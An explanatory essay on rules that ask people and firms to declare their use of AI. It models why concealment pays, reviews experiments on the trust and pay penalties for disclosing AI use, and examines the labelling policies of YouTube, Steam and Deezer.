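# Rules that rely on people and firms to declare AI use, and why they conceal it

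## How disclosure rules work and when concealment pays

A self-disclosure rule relies on a person or firm to declare a fact about AI that others cannot easily see. Schools, scientific journals, copyright offices and video platforms have adopted such rules since generative AI (software that produces text, images, sound or code on request) came into general use. Teachers ask students whether a chatbot helped with an essay, and journals ask authors a similar question. Governments have begun to require frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, to report on the risks of those models and on accidents involving them.

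Outsiders have few ways besides disclosure to learn whether someone used AI. A finished essay carries no dependable trace of how it was written, and detectors, programs that estimate whether AI made a text, image or sound, both miss AI work and flag human work. *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?* (Wu, Zhang and Mehra, 2026) cites tests from 2023 in which leading detectors often scored below 80% accuracy. Cornelia Walther, a visiting scholar at the Wharton School, describes how a rule meant to secure honesty then has to rely on honesty to work.

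Any disclosure rule can be defined by who declares, to whom, and what happens as a result. On a video platform such as YouTube, the uploader declares AI use to the platform and its viewers, and the video gets a label. A student declares it to the teacher who will mark the essay. A company that reports an accident to a regulator in confidence faces different consequences from one that has to publish the same report.

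The subject of the declaration also matters. Some rules ask whether a person used AI in a particular piece of work. Many people have to answer, each about a small private act, and those who used no AI have nothing to declare. Other rules ask developers about their own systems. These developers are few and well known, and everybody assumes they have something to disclose, since a company that has built a model has normally tested it. But outsiders cannot see how much the company left out. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market for Lemons?* (2026), a study of hidden quality in AI markets, makes this point about model cards, developers' published accounts of a model's abilities, tests, limits and risks. Developers can choose what to include in a voluntary card, and they benefit from being selective where no enforceable rule prevents it. Reports of safety incidents are more like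 the student's essay in this respect, because the public does not know whether there was an incident at all.

### The basic condition

Suppose that a party cares only about its own interests, and that a rule obliges it to declare some AI use or some incident. Declaring costs it D, the disclosure penalty: the trust, marks, legal protection, votes or reputation that it loses by being honest. (D is often well above zero. As Walther notes, people think less of an advertisement once they learn that AI made it.) Hiding costs nothing unless the truth comes out. Call the chance of that q. If the truth does come out, the party pays a sanction P for having hidden it and suffers an exposure loss T, the trust or reputation that goes when others reveal what it concealed. The expected cost of hiding is q × (P + T), so the party discloses when

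D < q × (P + T)

Suppose D = 10, P = 30 and T = 10, in any suitable unit. If the chance of discovery, q, is 0.1, the expected loss from hiding is 0.1 × (30 + 10) = 4. The loss from disclosing is 10, so hiding is the better choice. If q is 0.3, the expected loss from hiding is 12, so disclosing is better. The two losses are equal at q = 0.25. Here q is the party's own estimate of the chance of discovery, which may differ from the true chance.

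T includes D, because an audience that discovers concealed AI use learns about the AI as well as the concealment. T also includes any extra distrust that the concealment provokes. In the model of Wu and colleagues, viewers value labelled AI content at a fraction f of its quality v, so D is v(1 − f). If the platform catches an unlabelled item, viewers discount it by a further factor k for the dishonesty and value it at fkv. T is then v(1 − fk), which is larger than D because k is below 1.

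In the worked example, T equals D, which means the audience does not mind the concealment itself. Without the sanction, the condition becomes 10 < q × 10, which cannot hold for any q below 1. So if nobody punishes or resents concealment, concealing AI use is the better choice unless detection is certain.

Rule-makers can change either side of the inequality. Doubling the sanction to 60 lowers the break-even chance of discovery from 0.25 to about 0.14. Halving the disclosure penalty to 5 has the same effect, because T also falls by 5, and it doesn't require harsher punishment for anyone. Regulators in some other fields also reduce the penalty for those who report themselves.

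The condition also gives some idea of who will disclose. Wu and colleagues illustrate their model with a detector that is right 60% of the time and a k of 0.8. If AI work is as good as human work and there is no sanction, a creator who has used AI then gains from labelling the work only if the audience values labelled work at 77% or more of its quality. A sanction worth a fifth of the item's value lowers the cutoff to 54%. In both cases, labels appear mainly on work for audiences who don't much mind AI, so they are of little use to the viewers who object to it most.

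### Why silence is not proof of concealment

The condition describes someone who places no value on honesty for its own sake, but most people do value it. Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond (2019), in *Preferences for Truth-telling*, combined data from 90 experimental studies of how people report private information and found that they lie surprisingly little, even though economists had long assumed that people would misreport whenever they gained from it. If h is what a person would give up to avoid lying, the condition becomes D < q × (P + T) + h. In the worked example, hiding saves 6 at q = 0.1, so someone with an h above 6 would disclose. The wording of the form probably matters, because a compulsory yes-or-no question forces a concealer to lie outright, whereas a rule that only asks AI users to add a statement lets the concealer say nothing. It is less clear that people's dislike of lying extends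 to saying nothing.

Other people stay silent because they do not think the rule applies to them. *The Journal of Prompt-Engineered (Moral) Philosophy* (2025), a paper on AI-assisted research in ethics, points out that terms such as "substantial AI assistance" have no precise boundary, and describes how authors settle the doubt in their own favour. Someone who develops an argument in long exchanges with a chatbot and then heavily revises the draft by hand comes to see the chatbot's help as scaffolding that is no longer part of the work. Authors also begin to compare themselves with an imagined colleague who accepts whatever the machine produces, rather than one who works without AI. Walther gives the example of a graphic designer who takes first concepts from AI and then reworks them at length. There is no agreed threshold at which that work becomes "AI-assisted". Such ambiguity shades into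 concealment, because people have good reason to read a vague rule narrowly when D is large.

People also often forget what came from AI. Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Memory Gap*, had 184 people think up short solutions to practical problems and write a sentence about each, sometimes alone and sometimes with a chatbot. A week later, the participants saw their sentences again, mixed with ones they had never seen. For each sentence they remembered working on, they said whether the idea, and then the wording, had come from themselves or from work with AI.

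Participants named the source of the idea correctly in 65.8% of cases. The estimate was 92.4% for solutions they had produced entirely alone, but 37.7% when the chatbot had supplied the idea and they had written the sentence themselves. In that last case, they claimed the chatbot's idea as their own more often than not. Nobody in the experiment stood to lose anything by admitting to AI use, so concealment cannot explain the result. Participants also overrated their own accuracy. They made the opposite error too, crediting AI with about a third of their own ideas when the chatbot had helped with the wording. The ideas were only a few words long, and an author may well remember a book chapter better. But authors often have to declare AI use months later, and, as Zindulka and colleagues note, sometimes under rules that a journal introduced after they had written the draft.

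In medicine, researchers have been able to check declarations against an outside record. Five makers of hip and knee prostheses had made public their payments to physicians in 2007. *Accuracy of conflict-of-interest disclosures reported by physicians* (Okike, Kocher and colleagues, 2009) compared those payments with what the recipients declared at the 2008 meeting of the American Academy of Orthopaedic Surgeons. The physicians had declared 245 of 344 payments, or 71.2%. The researchers then asked those with undeclared payments for their reasons, and 36, or two in five, replied. Fourteen thought the payment had nothing to do with their presentation, five had misunderstood the requirements, and four said that they had declared the payment but the programme had omitted it by mistake. Some of these explanations may be excuses, but they fit the rest of the evidence that a missing declaration does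 not prove concealment. Heavier sanctions deter people who conceal on purpose but do much less for authors who misread the rule or forgot, who would be helped more by a clearer definition or a log of the work.

### Unravelling, and why it stops

So far, the audience has learned nothing unless someone declares or gets caught. A real audience can also draw conclusions from silence, and two papers from 1981 showed how much it can learn this way. To illustrate their argument, suppose three sellers each have one closed box of apples, with 90 in one box, 60 in another and 30 in the third. Buyers know these three numbers but not which box is which, and they pay 1 for each apple they expect to get. A seller may label the box or leave it blank, but cannot lie, because the buyer will count the apples afterwards.

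1. If all three boxes are blank, buyers expect 60 apples and pay 60 for any of them. The seller with 90 apples is losing 30, and so labels the box and gets 90.
2. Buyers now know that the blank boxes hold 60 and 30, and they offer 45 for either. The seller with 60 apples can do better by labelling, and does.
3. One blank box remains. Buyers know that it holds 30 apples and pay 30. Its seller has gained nothing by staying silent.

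In what economists call unravelling, the audience comes to treat silence as bad news, and one party after another discloses. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, showed that this can happen even with only one seller. If the seller's label promises at least six apples, buyers conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised seven. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved a similar result for a salesman with several pieces of evidence, who can withhold any of them but can't falsify them. The buyer adopts what Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism", assuming the worst about anything withheld, so the salesman does best by revealing everything. If disclosure of AI use worked this way, a law against false statements would be enough, and no rule compelling disclosure would be needed.

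There are two main reasons why it does not. The first is that both proofs assume the buyer can check claims at no cost. A diamond seller can guarantee a weight, to use one of Grossman's examples, but a doctor cannot guarantee being the best ulcer specialist in the world. An author who used no AI is closer to the doctor. Unravelling has to start with whoever has the best news, and here that person usually cannot prove it.

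The proofs also assume that the audience knows the silent party has something to disclose. Milgrom acknowledged that his model in effect lets the buyer verify a statement such as "I have reported everything I know", and he did not explore the case where the buyer cannot. Dye (1985) studied that case in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, using company managers who may or may not have private news about their firm.

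Suppose the apple market is large, the three sizes of box are equally common, and half of all sellers have never counted their apples, so they have nothing to put on a label. Buyers cannot tell who these sellers are. An uncounted box holds 60 apples on average. If the only sellers who count their apples and leave the box blank are those with 30, then three in four blank boxes are uncounted, and a blank box is worth 0.75 × 60 + 0.25 × 30 = 52.5. A seller who knows that the box holds 60 still labels it, but one who knows that it holds 30 leaves it blank and receives 52.5. Buyers pay the right price for blank boxes on average, but they overpay the seller with 30 apples because they cannot tell a seller who is hiding a low count from one who has no count.

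This problem is especially acute for declarations of AI use, because people who used no AI are also right to say nothing. If 30 in every 100 silent authors used AI, and readers take 10 points off work they know to be AI-assisted, a careful reader who cannot tell the authors apart will take 3 points off each of them. The 30 who concealed their AI use then lose 3 points instead of 10, and the 70 who used none also lose 3 because of them.

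With model cards, the audience does know that test results exist, so unravelling has a better chance. But Milgrom also showed that when a buyer can take in only some of the evidence, the salesman shows the most favourable pieces, and this applies to model cards too. Real audiences are also less suspicious than the theory requires. In a simple disclosure game that Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) ran with human players for *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, senders disclosed good information and withheld bad, and many receivers were not sceptical enough about silence unless they got repeated feedback on their guesses. A reader who never learns which silent authors used AI gets no such feedback.

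### Two ways a rule can fail

Disclosure rules can lead people to hide their AI use, or to give up useful AI use to avoid declaring it, and stricter enforcement may only replace the first problem with the second. Let B be what using AI is worth to someone. Using it openly yields B − D, using it secretly yields B − q × (P + T), and not using it yields nothing. Under the earlier numbers, if q = 0.1, the expected loss from hiding is 4, so a person for whom B is 8 uses AI and conceals it. If q = 0.3, the expected loss from hiding is 12 and the loss from declaring is 10. Both exceed 8, so the person stops using AI instead of declaring it.

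Almog (2025), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, measured this kind of avoidance in a paid job. Almog hired 450 freelancers to sort images with AI recommendations and offered a second job at double pay to those whom an evaluator rated highly. Some workers knew that the evaluator would see only their accuracy, while others knew that the evaluator would also see how often they changed an answer to match the AI. Workers switched to the AI's answer in 30.5% of cases when their reliance was private and 26.2% when it was visible. Accuracy was 79.1% in the private group and 76.4% in the visible group. Workers whose reliance was visible spent longer on their own first answers, but those answers were no better. Workers in both groups knew that the evaluator had been told to judge their expected accuracy on the same AI-assisted task, so following good advice should have helped them. Telling workers that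 the evaluator knew of their strong record on the platform did not remove the effect. The experiment made reliance visible without requiring anyone to declare it, so the result is evidence only about avoidance. Under a self-disclosure rule, some of these workers would presumably have used the AI without declaring it.

When people avoid an activity so that they don't have to disclose it, whether this does harm depends on what they give up. In the model of Wu and colleagues, compulsory disclosure always lowers creators' total profit, and it raises the overall quality of content only if AI work is worse than human work. A student who stops using a chatbot may learn more. But if a frontier developer skips a test because it would have to report a bad result, nobody, including the developer, learns about the danger.

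## What admitting AI use costs workers and writers

In most experiments on the disclosure penalty, researchers ask people to rate a piece of work, or a worker based on a short description, and vary only whether AI is mentioned. Any difference in the ratings therefore comes from what people think of AI use.

*Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025) reports four experiments with 4,439 participants. In one of them, 1,215 people read about an employee who had help from AI, had help from a colleague or worked alone. They thought the AI users less capable and more dependent on others than the employees who had a colleague's help or none, and also judged them lazier and less conscientious, according to *People who use AI may pay a social price* (Dolan, 2025). The researchers varied the employee's age, gender and occupation across 384 versions of the description,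 and the penalty appeared regardless.

In another of the experiments, 1,718 people acted as hiring managers and chose between a candidate who used AI every day and one who never did. They knew that their own pay would depend on how well the candidate they chose performed. Those who did not use AI themselves tended to pick the non-user, while those who used it often were more likely to pick the daily user.

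In these experiments, the evaluator learns that the employee uses AI without the employee admitting it, so there is no honesty to reward. *The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) tested disclosure itself in 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, and in every one, participants put less trust in people who disclosed AI use. *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) reports that students trusted a professor 16% less when they learned that the professor graded with AI, investors trusted firms 18% less when the firms' advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers who disclosed it 20% less. Glessmer (2025), a blogger on university teaching, notes that students also trusted the professor who graded with AI less than one who had left the grading to a human assistant.

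Schilke and Reimann explain the loss of trust by legitimacy, the sense that someone is doing a job in the accepted way. People assume that a human did the work, and declaring AI use corrects that assumption. In a follow-up, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (2026), they asked 94 participants to imagine working in a warehouse and to read a letter in which the managing director dismissed a colleague. Some participants, chosen at random, saw that the director had drafted it with ChatGPT. They rated his way of working as less typical, and him as less committed and less authentic, than the others did. Their average trust in him was 2.38, about 15% lower than the others' 2.81.

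The gap was d = 0.46, where d is the difference between the two groups' average ratings divided by the spread of the individual ratings. With a gap of that size, about 63% of the time a random participant who knew about ChatGPT would trust the director less than one who did not. The study had only 94 participants, so the true effect could be a good deal smaller or larger, although a replication found the same pattern.

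Creative writers seem to lose less. In *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, Raj, Berg and Seamans ran 16 experiments in which 27,491 participants rated samples of creative writing by ChatGPT. The researchers varied whether participants believed that AI had written them. Disclosing AI use lowered ratings by an average of 6.2%, according to a summary by the business school Michigan Ross. Ratings also fell when participants believed that a human had written the piece with AI's help. Much of the effect came from participants finding the writing less authentic. Raj told the news site PsyPost that the experiments cannot show whether AI writes well or badly, because the text never changed.

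The 6.2% fall was in ratings of a text, while Schilke and Reimann measured trust in a person, and people can think less of a worker without faulting the work. *LLM or Human?* (2026), a study of research summaries, describes an experiment by Rae in which readers trusted a text just as much when its label mentioned AI, but thought its creator less qualified and less hard-working. Acar, Gai and colleagues (2025) found something similar in *The hidden penalty of using AI at work*, where 1,026 engineers reviewed identical code and those who believed its author had used AI rated the author's competence 9% lower.

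### Money, tasks and who loses most

The penalty extends to pay. *The AI Penalty* (Kim, Schweitzer and colleagues, 2026) reports 13 studies with 4,956 participants, who consistently set lower pay for workers who used AI than for those who did not. Some studies used hypothetical wages, but the effect also appeared when participants set real payments for gig workers. Participants set lower pay for AI users partly because they thought those workers had put in less effort.

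Almog found much the same in the image-sorting job, where freelancers had relied less on AI when an evaluator could see them do it. Almog later rehired some of the workers and had them rate one another's records, which showed both accuracy and reliance on AI. On average, they marked a worker down slightly more for accepting three additional AI recommendations than for getting one answer wrong. These evaluators had done the same job with the same tool and could see each worker's accuracy, so they had little reason to treat reliance on AI as a sign of poor work.

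How harshly people judge AI use depends on the task. In six British studies with nearly 4,000 people, Claessens, Veitch and Everett (*Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence*, 2025) found the harshest judgements for personal writing and much milder ones for practical tasks such as coding or scheduling. Everett's explanation is that people who hand a social task to AI seem to care less about what it represents. In one case, Reif and colleagues found no penalty. When the job was digital and plainly suited to AI, such as sending personalised emails, evaluators thought AI users slightly better suited to it than other candidates.

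The evidence on who loses most is mixed. In the study of engineers, the penalty was larger for women and older workers, even though, according to HR Reporter, reviewers rated the men's and women's code equally. Fortune (2026) describes a study of identical AI-assisted CVs, one under the name Emily and the other under James. Emily's was twice as likely to raise doubts about competence. One evaluator complained that she "can't even write a CV herself", while another thought James had "just needed a bit of help". But Reif and colleagues found no difference by gender or age. *Influence of physician and consumer demographics on AI-use penalties in primary care* reports that 1,030 people who judged advertisements for fictitious family doctors rated those who stated that they used AI as less warm and less competent, and were less willing to book an appointment with them, largely regardless of the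 doctor's gender or age. If women do lose more, at least in engineering, a rule that makes everyone declare AI use harms them more than it harms men and gives them more reason to hide it.

### Attempts to soften the penalty

Several teams have tried to remove the penalty, mostly without success. Schilke and Reimann had people say that they had used AI only for proofreading, or that a human had reviewed the output, and trust still fell. They add in *I Use AI at Work*, an article for EGADE Business School, that presenting AI as just a tool did not help either. Trust also fell whether the disclosure was voluntary or compulsory, and audiences were no more lenient toward people who were only obeying a rule.

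Raj and colleagues instead changed how they described the AI. They told some participants that the model was highly capable, and in other versions they gave it a name and a gender. Readers still marked the writing down. Raj told PsyPost that the team had tried to "break" the effect and found it "really sticky".

Presenting AI use as a service to the team is the only wording that has had some success. In spring 2026, Atlassian ran an experiment in which 961 American office workers judged the same email summarising a business proposal. This wording reduced the stigma but did not remove it. Atlassian sells software for teamwork, so it has an interest in that result.

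Wording can change how much of the work an audience believes the AI did, but these attempts seem to fail because people object to any AI involvement, which even the mildest honest declaration has to admit. In their follow-up, Schilke and Reimann suggest changing what people expect instead, for example with a campaign that presents AI use as a normal part of the role. They also warn that compulsory disclosure needs firm enforcement, because otherwise the people who comply bear the whole penalty while those who ignore the rule keep their reputations.

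### Exposure by someone else

Schilke and Reimann found that trust fell further when a third party revealed a person's AI use than when the person declared it, so T is larger than D in the condition for concealment. Writing for the University of Arizona, they describe a choice between declaring AI use and facing a possible backlash now, or concealing it and risking a greater loss of trust later.

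But hiding AI use can be the better choice. If there is no formal sanction, hiding it loses less trust on average than disclosing it whenever the chance of discovery is below D divided by T, where D is the trust lost through disclosure and T is the trust lost through exposure. That threshold is 50% if exposure reduces trust by twice as much as disclosure does, and 33% if it reduces trust by three times as much. Exposure cannot destroy more than all of an audience's trust, which limits how low the threshold can fall. The firms that disclosed AI in their advertisements lost 18% of their audience's trust, so even if exposure had destroyed all of it, they would have done better to hide their AI use whenever the chance of discovery was below 18%. For the 6.2% loss in the creative-writing experiments, the same worst-case threshold is about 6%.

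This arithmetic leaves out dismissal, lawsuits and other sanctions. It also treats each piece of work separately, which suits a one-off commission better than a permanent job. If an employee hides AI use in 20 pieces of work and each has a 5% chance of being discovered, the chance that at least one is discovered is 64%. Once colleagues know about one case, they may doubt everything else the employee has handed in.

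*Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission* (2026), a study of freelance work, points out that a freelancer's next job depends heavily on public reviews and platform scores. One disappointed client can therefore hurt a freelancer's chances with every later client. This makes both disclosing AI use and being caught hiding it more damaging, but the harm is certain only for freelancers who disclose, because those who hide it may never be caught.

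Hiding AI use also depends on what readers assume when they are told nothing about it. *Blissful (A)Ignorance* (2025) tested this with everyday written messages. Recipients who knew that AI had generated a message thought much less of the sender than those who believed a person had written it. Recipients who were told nothing about AI had almost exactly the same impression as those who were told a person was the author. Even when prompted to consider that AI might have written the whole message, participants formed impressions much closer to those of a human-written message than an AI-generated one. Yet almost half of the participants said they had used AI to write messages in the previous two weeks. They also seemed to underestimate how common this was, especially among people close to them.

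Senders who keep quiet lose almost nothing, even in front of people who do the same themselves, so this is far from unravelling, in which audiences treat silence as bad news. Research writing may be an exception. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (2026) describes an experiment by Akpinar and colleagues in which readers of abstracts without a disclosure began to speculate about who or what had written them. A disclosure ended that suspicion and made readers trust the text more. Writers have more reason to be honest with an audience that is already suspicious, because silence then also counts against them. The kind of AI use still mattered. Readers gave the highest clarity ratings to abstracts written by a human and edited by AI, and the lowest quality and trust ratings to those written entirely by AI.

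### What people say about hiding AI use

Workers expect others to think less of them for using AI. Reif and colleagues asked 497 people to imagine doing a task at work with either a generative AI tool or an ordinary dashboard. Those who imagined using AI expected managers and colleagues to think them lazier and easier to replace, and said they would be less likely to tell others about the tool. In *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks* (2026), one respondent "would probably be ashamed to admit using the tools". Others would tell colleagues but not clients. One lecturer had the opposite worry and would not share a failed AI experiment with colleagues who "won't hear anything bad against it".

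At Microsoft, by contrast, 97.8% of 447 software engineers surveyed said they used AI to generate code, and their average comfort with disclosing this was 6.17 on a seven-point scale (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026, *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review*). Their average score for wanting others to know was somewhat lower but still high.

Asking employees whether they are comfortable disclosing AI use, or whether they would keep quiet about it, doesn't measure how many conceal it. Someone who is comfortable with disclosure may never mention the subject, and someone who told a survey they would keep quiet may admit it when a manager asks. Even a direct question about hiding AI use would mix people who are breaking a rule with people who have no rule to follow and haven't been asked, and with people who use AI so routinely that they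 no longer think it worth reporting. A survey of 777 researchers by Yusuf and colleagues, cited in *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research*, suggests that such normalisation and researchers' own judgement of what is appropriate are possible reasons for non-disclosure.

Surveys, like disclosure rules, depend on honest answers. Anonymity encourages honesty, but respondents may also misremember what they did, as participants in Zindulka and colleagues' study often did. A figure for hidden AI use would also be of little help in estimating D or q, because it could be high either because disclosure harms those who disclose or because nobody gets caught.

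### Whether the penalty holds among real colleagues

Most of the people in these experiments judged strangers. Reif told Dolan that evaluators were reporting first impressions, and that the effect might be weaker for someone with a long reputation for hard work. Schilke and Reimann also ask whether the effect is weaker in established relationships. Short descriptions probably exaggerate the effect of any label because they give evaluators little other information. In an office, people who learned that a colleague had used AI would also consider that colleague's record.

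A bad rating at work can have consequences that one in an experiment doesn't. *How Employee–AI Collaboration Influences Coworkers' Helping Behaviour* reports that coworkers give less help to employees who work with AI because they see those employees as dependent on it. If so, an employee who is open about using AI may find it harder to get work done.

It matters more whether evaluators use AI themselves. Acar and colleagues studied engineers at a large Chinese technology company where 41% of the reviewers had adopted AI. Nearly all of the penalty came from reviewers who had not. Butler and colleagues report an effect of d = −0.46 among non-adopters, −0.02 among adopters and −0.31 overall.

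Butler and colleagues then looked for the penalty at Microsoft, where almost everyone had adopted AI. Their 447 engineers each reviewed the same four pieces of code. For each piece, the researchers randomly varied whether an accompanying note disclosed AI use and whether the author was a junior or a very senior engineer. Disclosing AI use had no detectable effect on ratings of the code or its author. The effect on ratings of the author's competence was d = −0.07, and the margin of error ruled out a penalty as large as the one in the Chinese company. Reviewers did rate identical code and its author lower when the author was junior, so the method could detect bias.

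The two results are consistent. If adopters and non-adopters at Microsoft behaved like those in the Chinese company, a workforce with 97.8% adopters should show a d of about −0.03, which is close to what Butler and colleagues found. This gives some support to the idea that the penalty disappears as adoption spreads, though adopters may have been more favourable to AI to begin with. The null result is also weakened because the researchers did not check whether each participant had noticed the disclosure. At least some had, since reviewers mentioned AI in 28 of 238 pieces of feedback on code with the disclosure and 7 of 236 on code without it, but others probably had not.

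An earlier paper, *AI Does Not Alter Perceptions of Text Messages* (2024), found no evidence that labelling a text message as AI-assisted harmed how people saw it. *Blissful (A)Ignorance* found the opposite for messages. The difference may lie in the participants, who were mostly university students of science and technology in the earlier study, or in the labels, since saying that AI helped with a message admits less than saying that AI generated it.

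Schilke and Reimann found a weaker penalty among people who liked technology or thought AI accurate, but not among those who used AI often or knew it well. People, they write, "condemn others for using AI—even when doing so themselves". Almog's workers did this, penalising one another for relying on a tool they had all used. In the study of family doctors, younger participants reacted more strongly against AI use than older ones, so the penalty may not fade as one generation replaces another.

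One way to reconcile these findings is that an evaluator's own use of AI matters less than whether AI is an accepted part of the job. Microsoft's engineers write code with AI, and so do the colleagues whose code they review. But a student who uses a chatbot every day may still expect a professor to read essays personally. Schilke and Reimann's follow-up similarly predicts that if people no longer find AI use unusual, they may not ask whether the person using it is committed or sincere. On that reading, the disclosure penalty should shrink first among colleagues who do the same work with the same tools, and persist longest where clients, patients or readers believe they are paying for a person's own effort.

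## Content platforms that ask creators to label AI work

Viewers, players and listeners often believe they are paying for a person's own effort. YouTube and the game shop Steam ask creators to declare some uses of AI, while the music service Deezer relies on a detector.

### YouTube, Steam and Deezer

YouTube's *Disclosing use of GenAI content* mainly covers AI use that could mislead viewers about real events. Creators must declare AI use that makes a real person appear to say or do something they did not, alters footage of a real event or place, or produces a realistic scene that never happened. They must also declare AI-generated music if it is the main focus of the video. They do not have to declare a beauty filter, an obviously unreal scene, a clone of their own voice or an AI-written script, so a video can rely heavily on AI without needing a label.

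YouTube asks uploaders a yes-or-no question about AI use, so an uploader who hides it has to give a false answer. If they answer yes, YouTube adds a label to the video or its description. The company promises that declaring AI use will not limit a video's audience or its eligibility to earn money, so any disclosure penalty should come from viewers.

If the uploader answers no, YouTube may still add a label because its own AI tools produced the video, because the file carries a signed record of AI use, or because its detection software flagged the content. In most cases, an uploader can remove a label based only on detection by answering no again, but can't remove the other labels or any label that follows a manual review. YouTube can also remove content or suspend creators from the programme that pays them. It threatens this only for those who "consistently choose not to disclose", so concealing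 AI use in a single video carries almost no penalty.

Valve, which owns Steam, asks game developers about AI in a survey they complete before release, and it publishes what they declare on the game's store page. In January 2026 it narrowed the question to content that reaches players, such as artwork, sound, narrative and translations. PCGamesN reports that this includes the store page and marketing materials. Efficiency gains from AI tools are "not the focus of this section", according to Valve's wording as quoted by GosuGamers. A studio that uses AI only to sketch early ideas therefore seems to have nothing to declare. It is less clear whether developers must declare AI-generated code, because in March 2026 Valve's guide to the survey, *Content Survey*, still listed code among the AI content they should describe. If a game uses AI to generate content while people play, the developer must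 also explain what stops it from producing anything illegal.

Valve's staff compare the survey answers with the game before release, and players can report problems afterwards. The guide lists no specific sanction for hiding AI use. Reviewers can check a game for violence by playing it, but they can't easily tell whether a person painted the scenery. They are also short of time. *Valve just changed its Steam release rules amid a flood of AI games* (Dent, 2026) reports that Valve changed its procedures because new titles, many made with AI, had created a backlog of approvals.

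Even so, many developers declare AI use. CriticalPixel's *Steam AI Disclosures Hit 49.9% of New Releases* (2026) reports that, in an analysis of 63,600 games, the share of releases declaring AI use rose from 1.7% in January 2024 to 49.9% in October 2026. VGC's *Valve has 'significantly' rewritten Steam's rules for how developers must disclose AI use* notes that the true share is probably higher, because Valve relies on developers to declare it.

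Chen (2026), in *Steam AI Disclosure Linked to Fewer Positive Reviews*, reports that games that declare AI use get fewer positive reviews on average, and that games with more than 1,000 reviews are less likely to carry a declaration. It is hard to tell how much the declaration itself hurts developers. Players may rate games lower because of the label, but developers who rely on AI may also make worse games or sell fewer copies. The most popular studios may use less AI, or they may hide it more because they have more to lose. The head of Epic Games, which runs a rival shop, is sure that the label does harm and calls it a "Scarlet Letter", according to Koselke (2026), in *Epic Games boss calls Steam AI disclosures "really irresponsible of Valve"*.

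The studio Crystal Dynamics met a backlash after it declared AI use in its remake of *Tomb Raider*, although it described the finished content as "human-crafted". *'Tomb Raider' Remake Developed Using Some AI, Everyone Freaks, Crystal Dynamics Responds* points out that Valve's new wording did not require a declaration if that description is accurate. A studio that is unsure what the rule covers can thus suffer the disclosure penalty for being more open than it had to be. Yet 88.4% of games workers in a survey reported by PC Gamer wanted Valve to make developers declare any use of generative AI.

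Deezer has run a detector since the start of 2025. It tags tracks made entirely by AI and excludes them from recommendations, according to *28% of all music delivered to streaming is now fully AI-generated* (2025). Both consequences apply whether or not the uploader disclosed the use of AI, so a musician gains nothing by disclosing it and can avoid them only by getting past the detector. This is possible because the tool recognises only songs from certain generators, as Deezer's research team acknowledged in a published report, according to Michigan Public (2025).

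Deezer's tags have not stopped AI uploads, which rose from about 10,000 tracks a day in January 2025 to nearly 75,000, or 44% of all new tracks, in April 2026, according to Music Business Worldwide. But these tracks account for only 1–3% of plays, and Music In Africa's *Deezer ramps up fight against AI music fraud* reports that up to 85% of those plays were fraudulent in 2025, compared with 8% across the whole catalogue. Uploaders who collect royalties on fake plays don't need listeners to like the music, so a label does little to deter them. They would also be unlikely to declare their AI use truthfully, so Deezer has good reason not to depend on their declarations.

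### A model of hiding and declaring

Wu and colleagues model a platform that shares revenue with its creators. The platform first decides whether to require declarations and how heavily to punish creators it catches hiding AI use. Each creator then makes one item, either without AI, with AI and hiding it, or with AI and declaring it. Viewers respond to the item and any label, and the item earns revenue in proportion to how much they value it.

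| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| v | quality of AI work (human work has quality 1) | 1 |
| c | cost of making an item without AI | 0.5 |
| δ | cost of making it with AI, as a fraction of c | 0.5 |
| r | share of revenue that the platform keeps | 0.3 |
| f | fraction of its quality at which viewers value work they know to be AI | 0 to 1, depending on the creator |
| k | further factor that viewers apply if the creator hid the AI use | 0.8 |
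| β | chance that the detector classifies an item correctly | 0.6 |
| p | penalty for hidden AI use that the platform detects | 0 at first |

The creator's payoff from each choice is:

- No AI: (1 − r) − c
- Hidden AI: (1 − r)[β(fkv − p) + (1 − β)v] − δc
- Declared AI: (1 − r)fv − δc

The middle formula combines two outcomes. With probability β, the detector catches the item, viewers value it at fkv and the creator pays p. Otherwise, viewers think a human made it and value it at its full quality. The terms β and p correspond to q and P in the basic condition for concealment, but here creators can also choose not to use AI.

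In the example, a creator earns 0.2 without AI, 0.336f + 0.03 with hidden AI and 0.7f − 0.25 with declared AI. Hiding AI pays better than avoiding it once f is above 0.17 / 0.336 = 0.506, and declaring it pays better than hiding it once f is above 0.28 / 0.364 = 0.769. Creators in the model are spread evenly over the values of f, so about 51% avoid AI, 26% hide it and 23% declare it. Creators with the most hostile audiences avoid AI because they would lose too much if exposed, those with tolerant audiences declare it because they have little to lose from a label, and those in between hide it.

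In general, the cutoffs between the choices are:

- between no AI and hidden AI: f₁ = [(1 − r)(1 − (1 − β)v + βp) − c(1 − δ)] / [(1 − r)βkv]
- between hidden and declared AI: f₂ = [(1 − β)v − βp] / [(1 − βk)v]
- between no AI and declared AI, if nobody hides it: f₁₂ = [1 − r − c(1 − δ)] / [(1 − r)v]

A penalty raises f₁ and lowers f₂, which shrinks the group that hides AI from both ends. In the example, the group disappears at a penalty of about 0.11, or 11% of the revenue from a human-made item. The formula for this penalty has a misprint in the paper's main text, but the version in the appendix gives the right figure. At that penalty, the cutoff f₁₂ is 0.643, so 64% of creators avoid AI and 36% declare it. Just over half of those who would otherwise have hidden their AI use stop using AI, and the rest declare it.

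An accurate enough detector can stop creators from hiding AI use even without a penalty. In this example, an accuracy of about 0.74 is enough.

| Rule | Accuracy | Penalty | No AI | Hidden AI | Declared AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration not required | 0.6 | none | 40% | 60% (undeclared) | – |
| Declaration required | 0.6 | 0 | 51% | 26% | 23% |
| Declaration required | 0.6 | 0.11 | 64% | 0% | 36% |
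| Declaration required | 0.9 | 0 | 64% | 0% | 36% |

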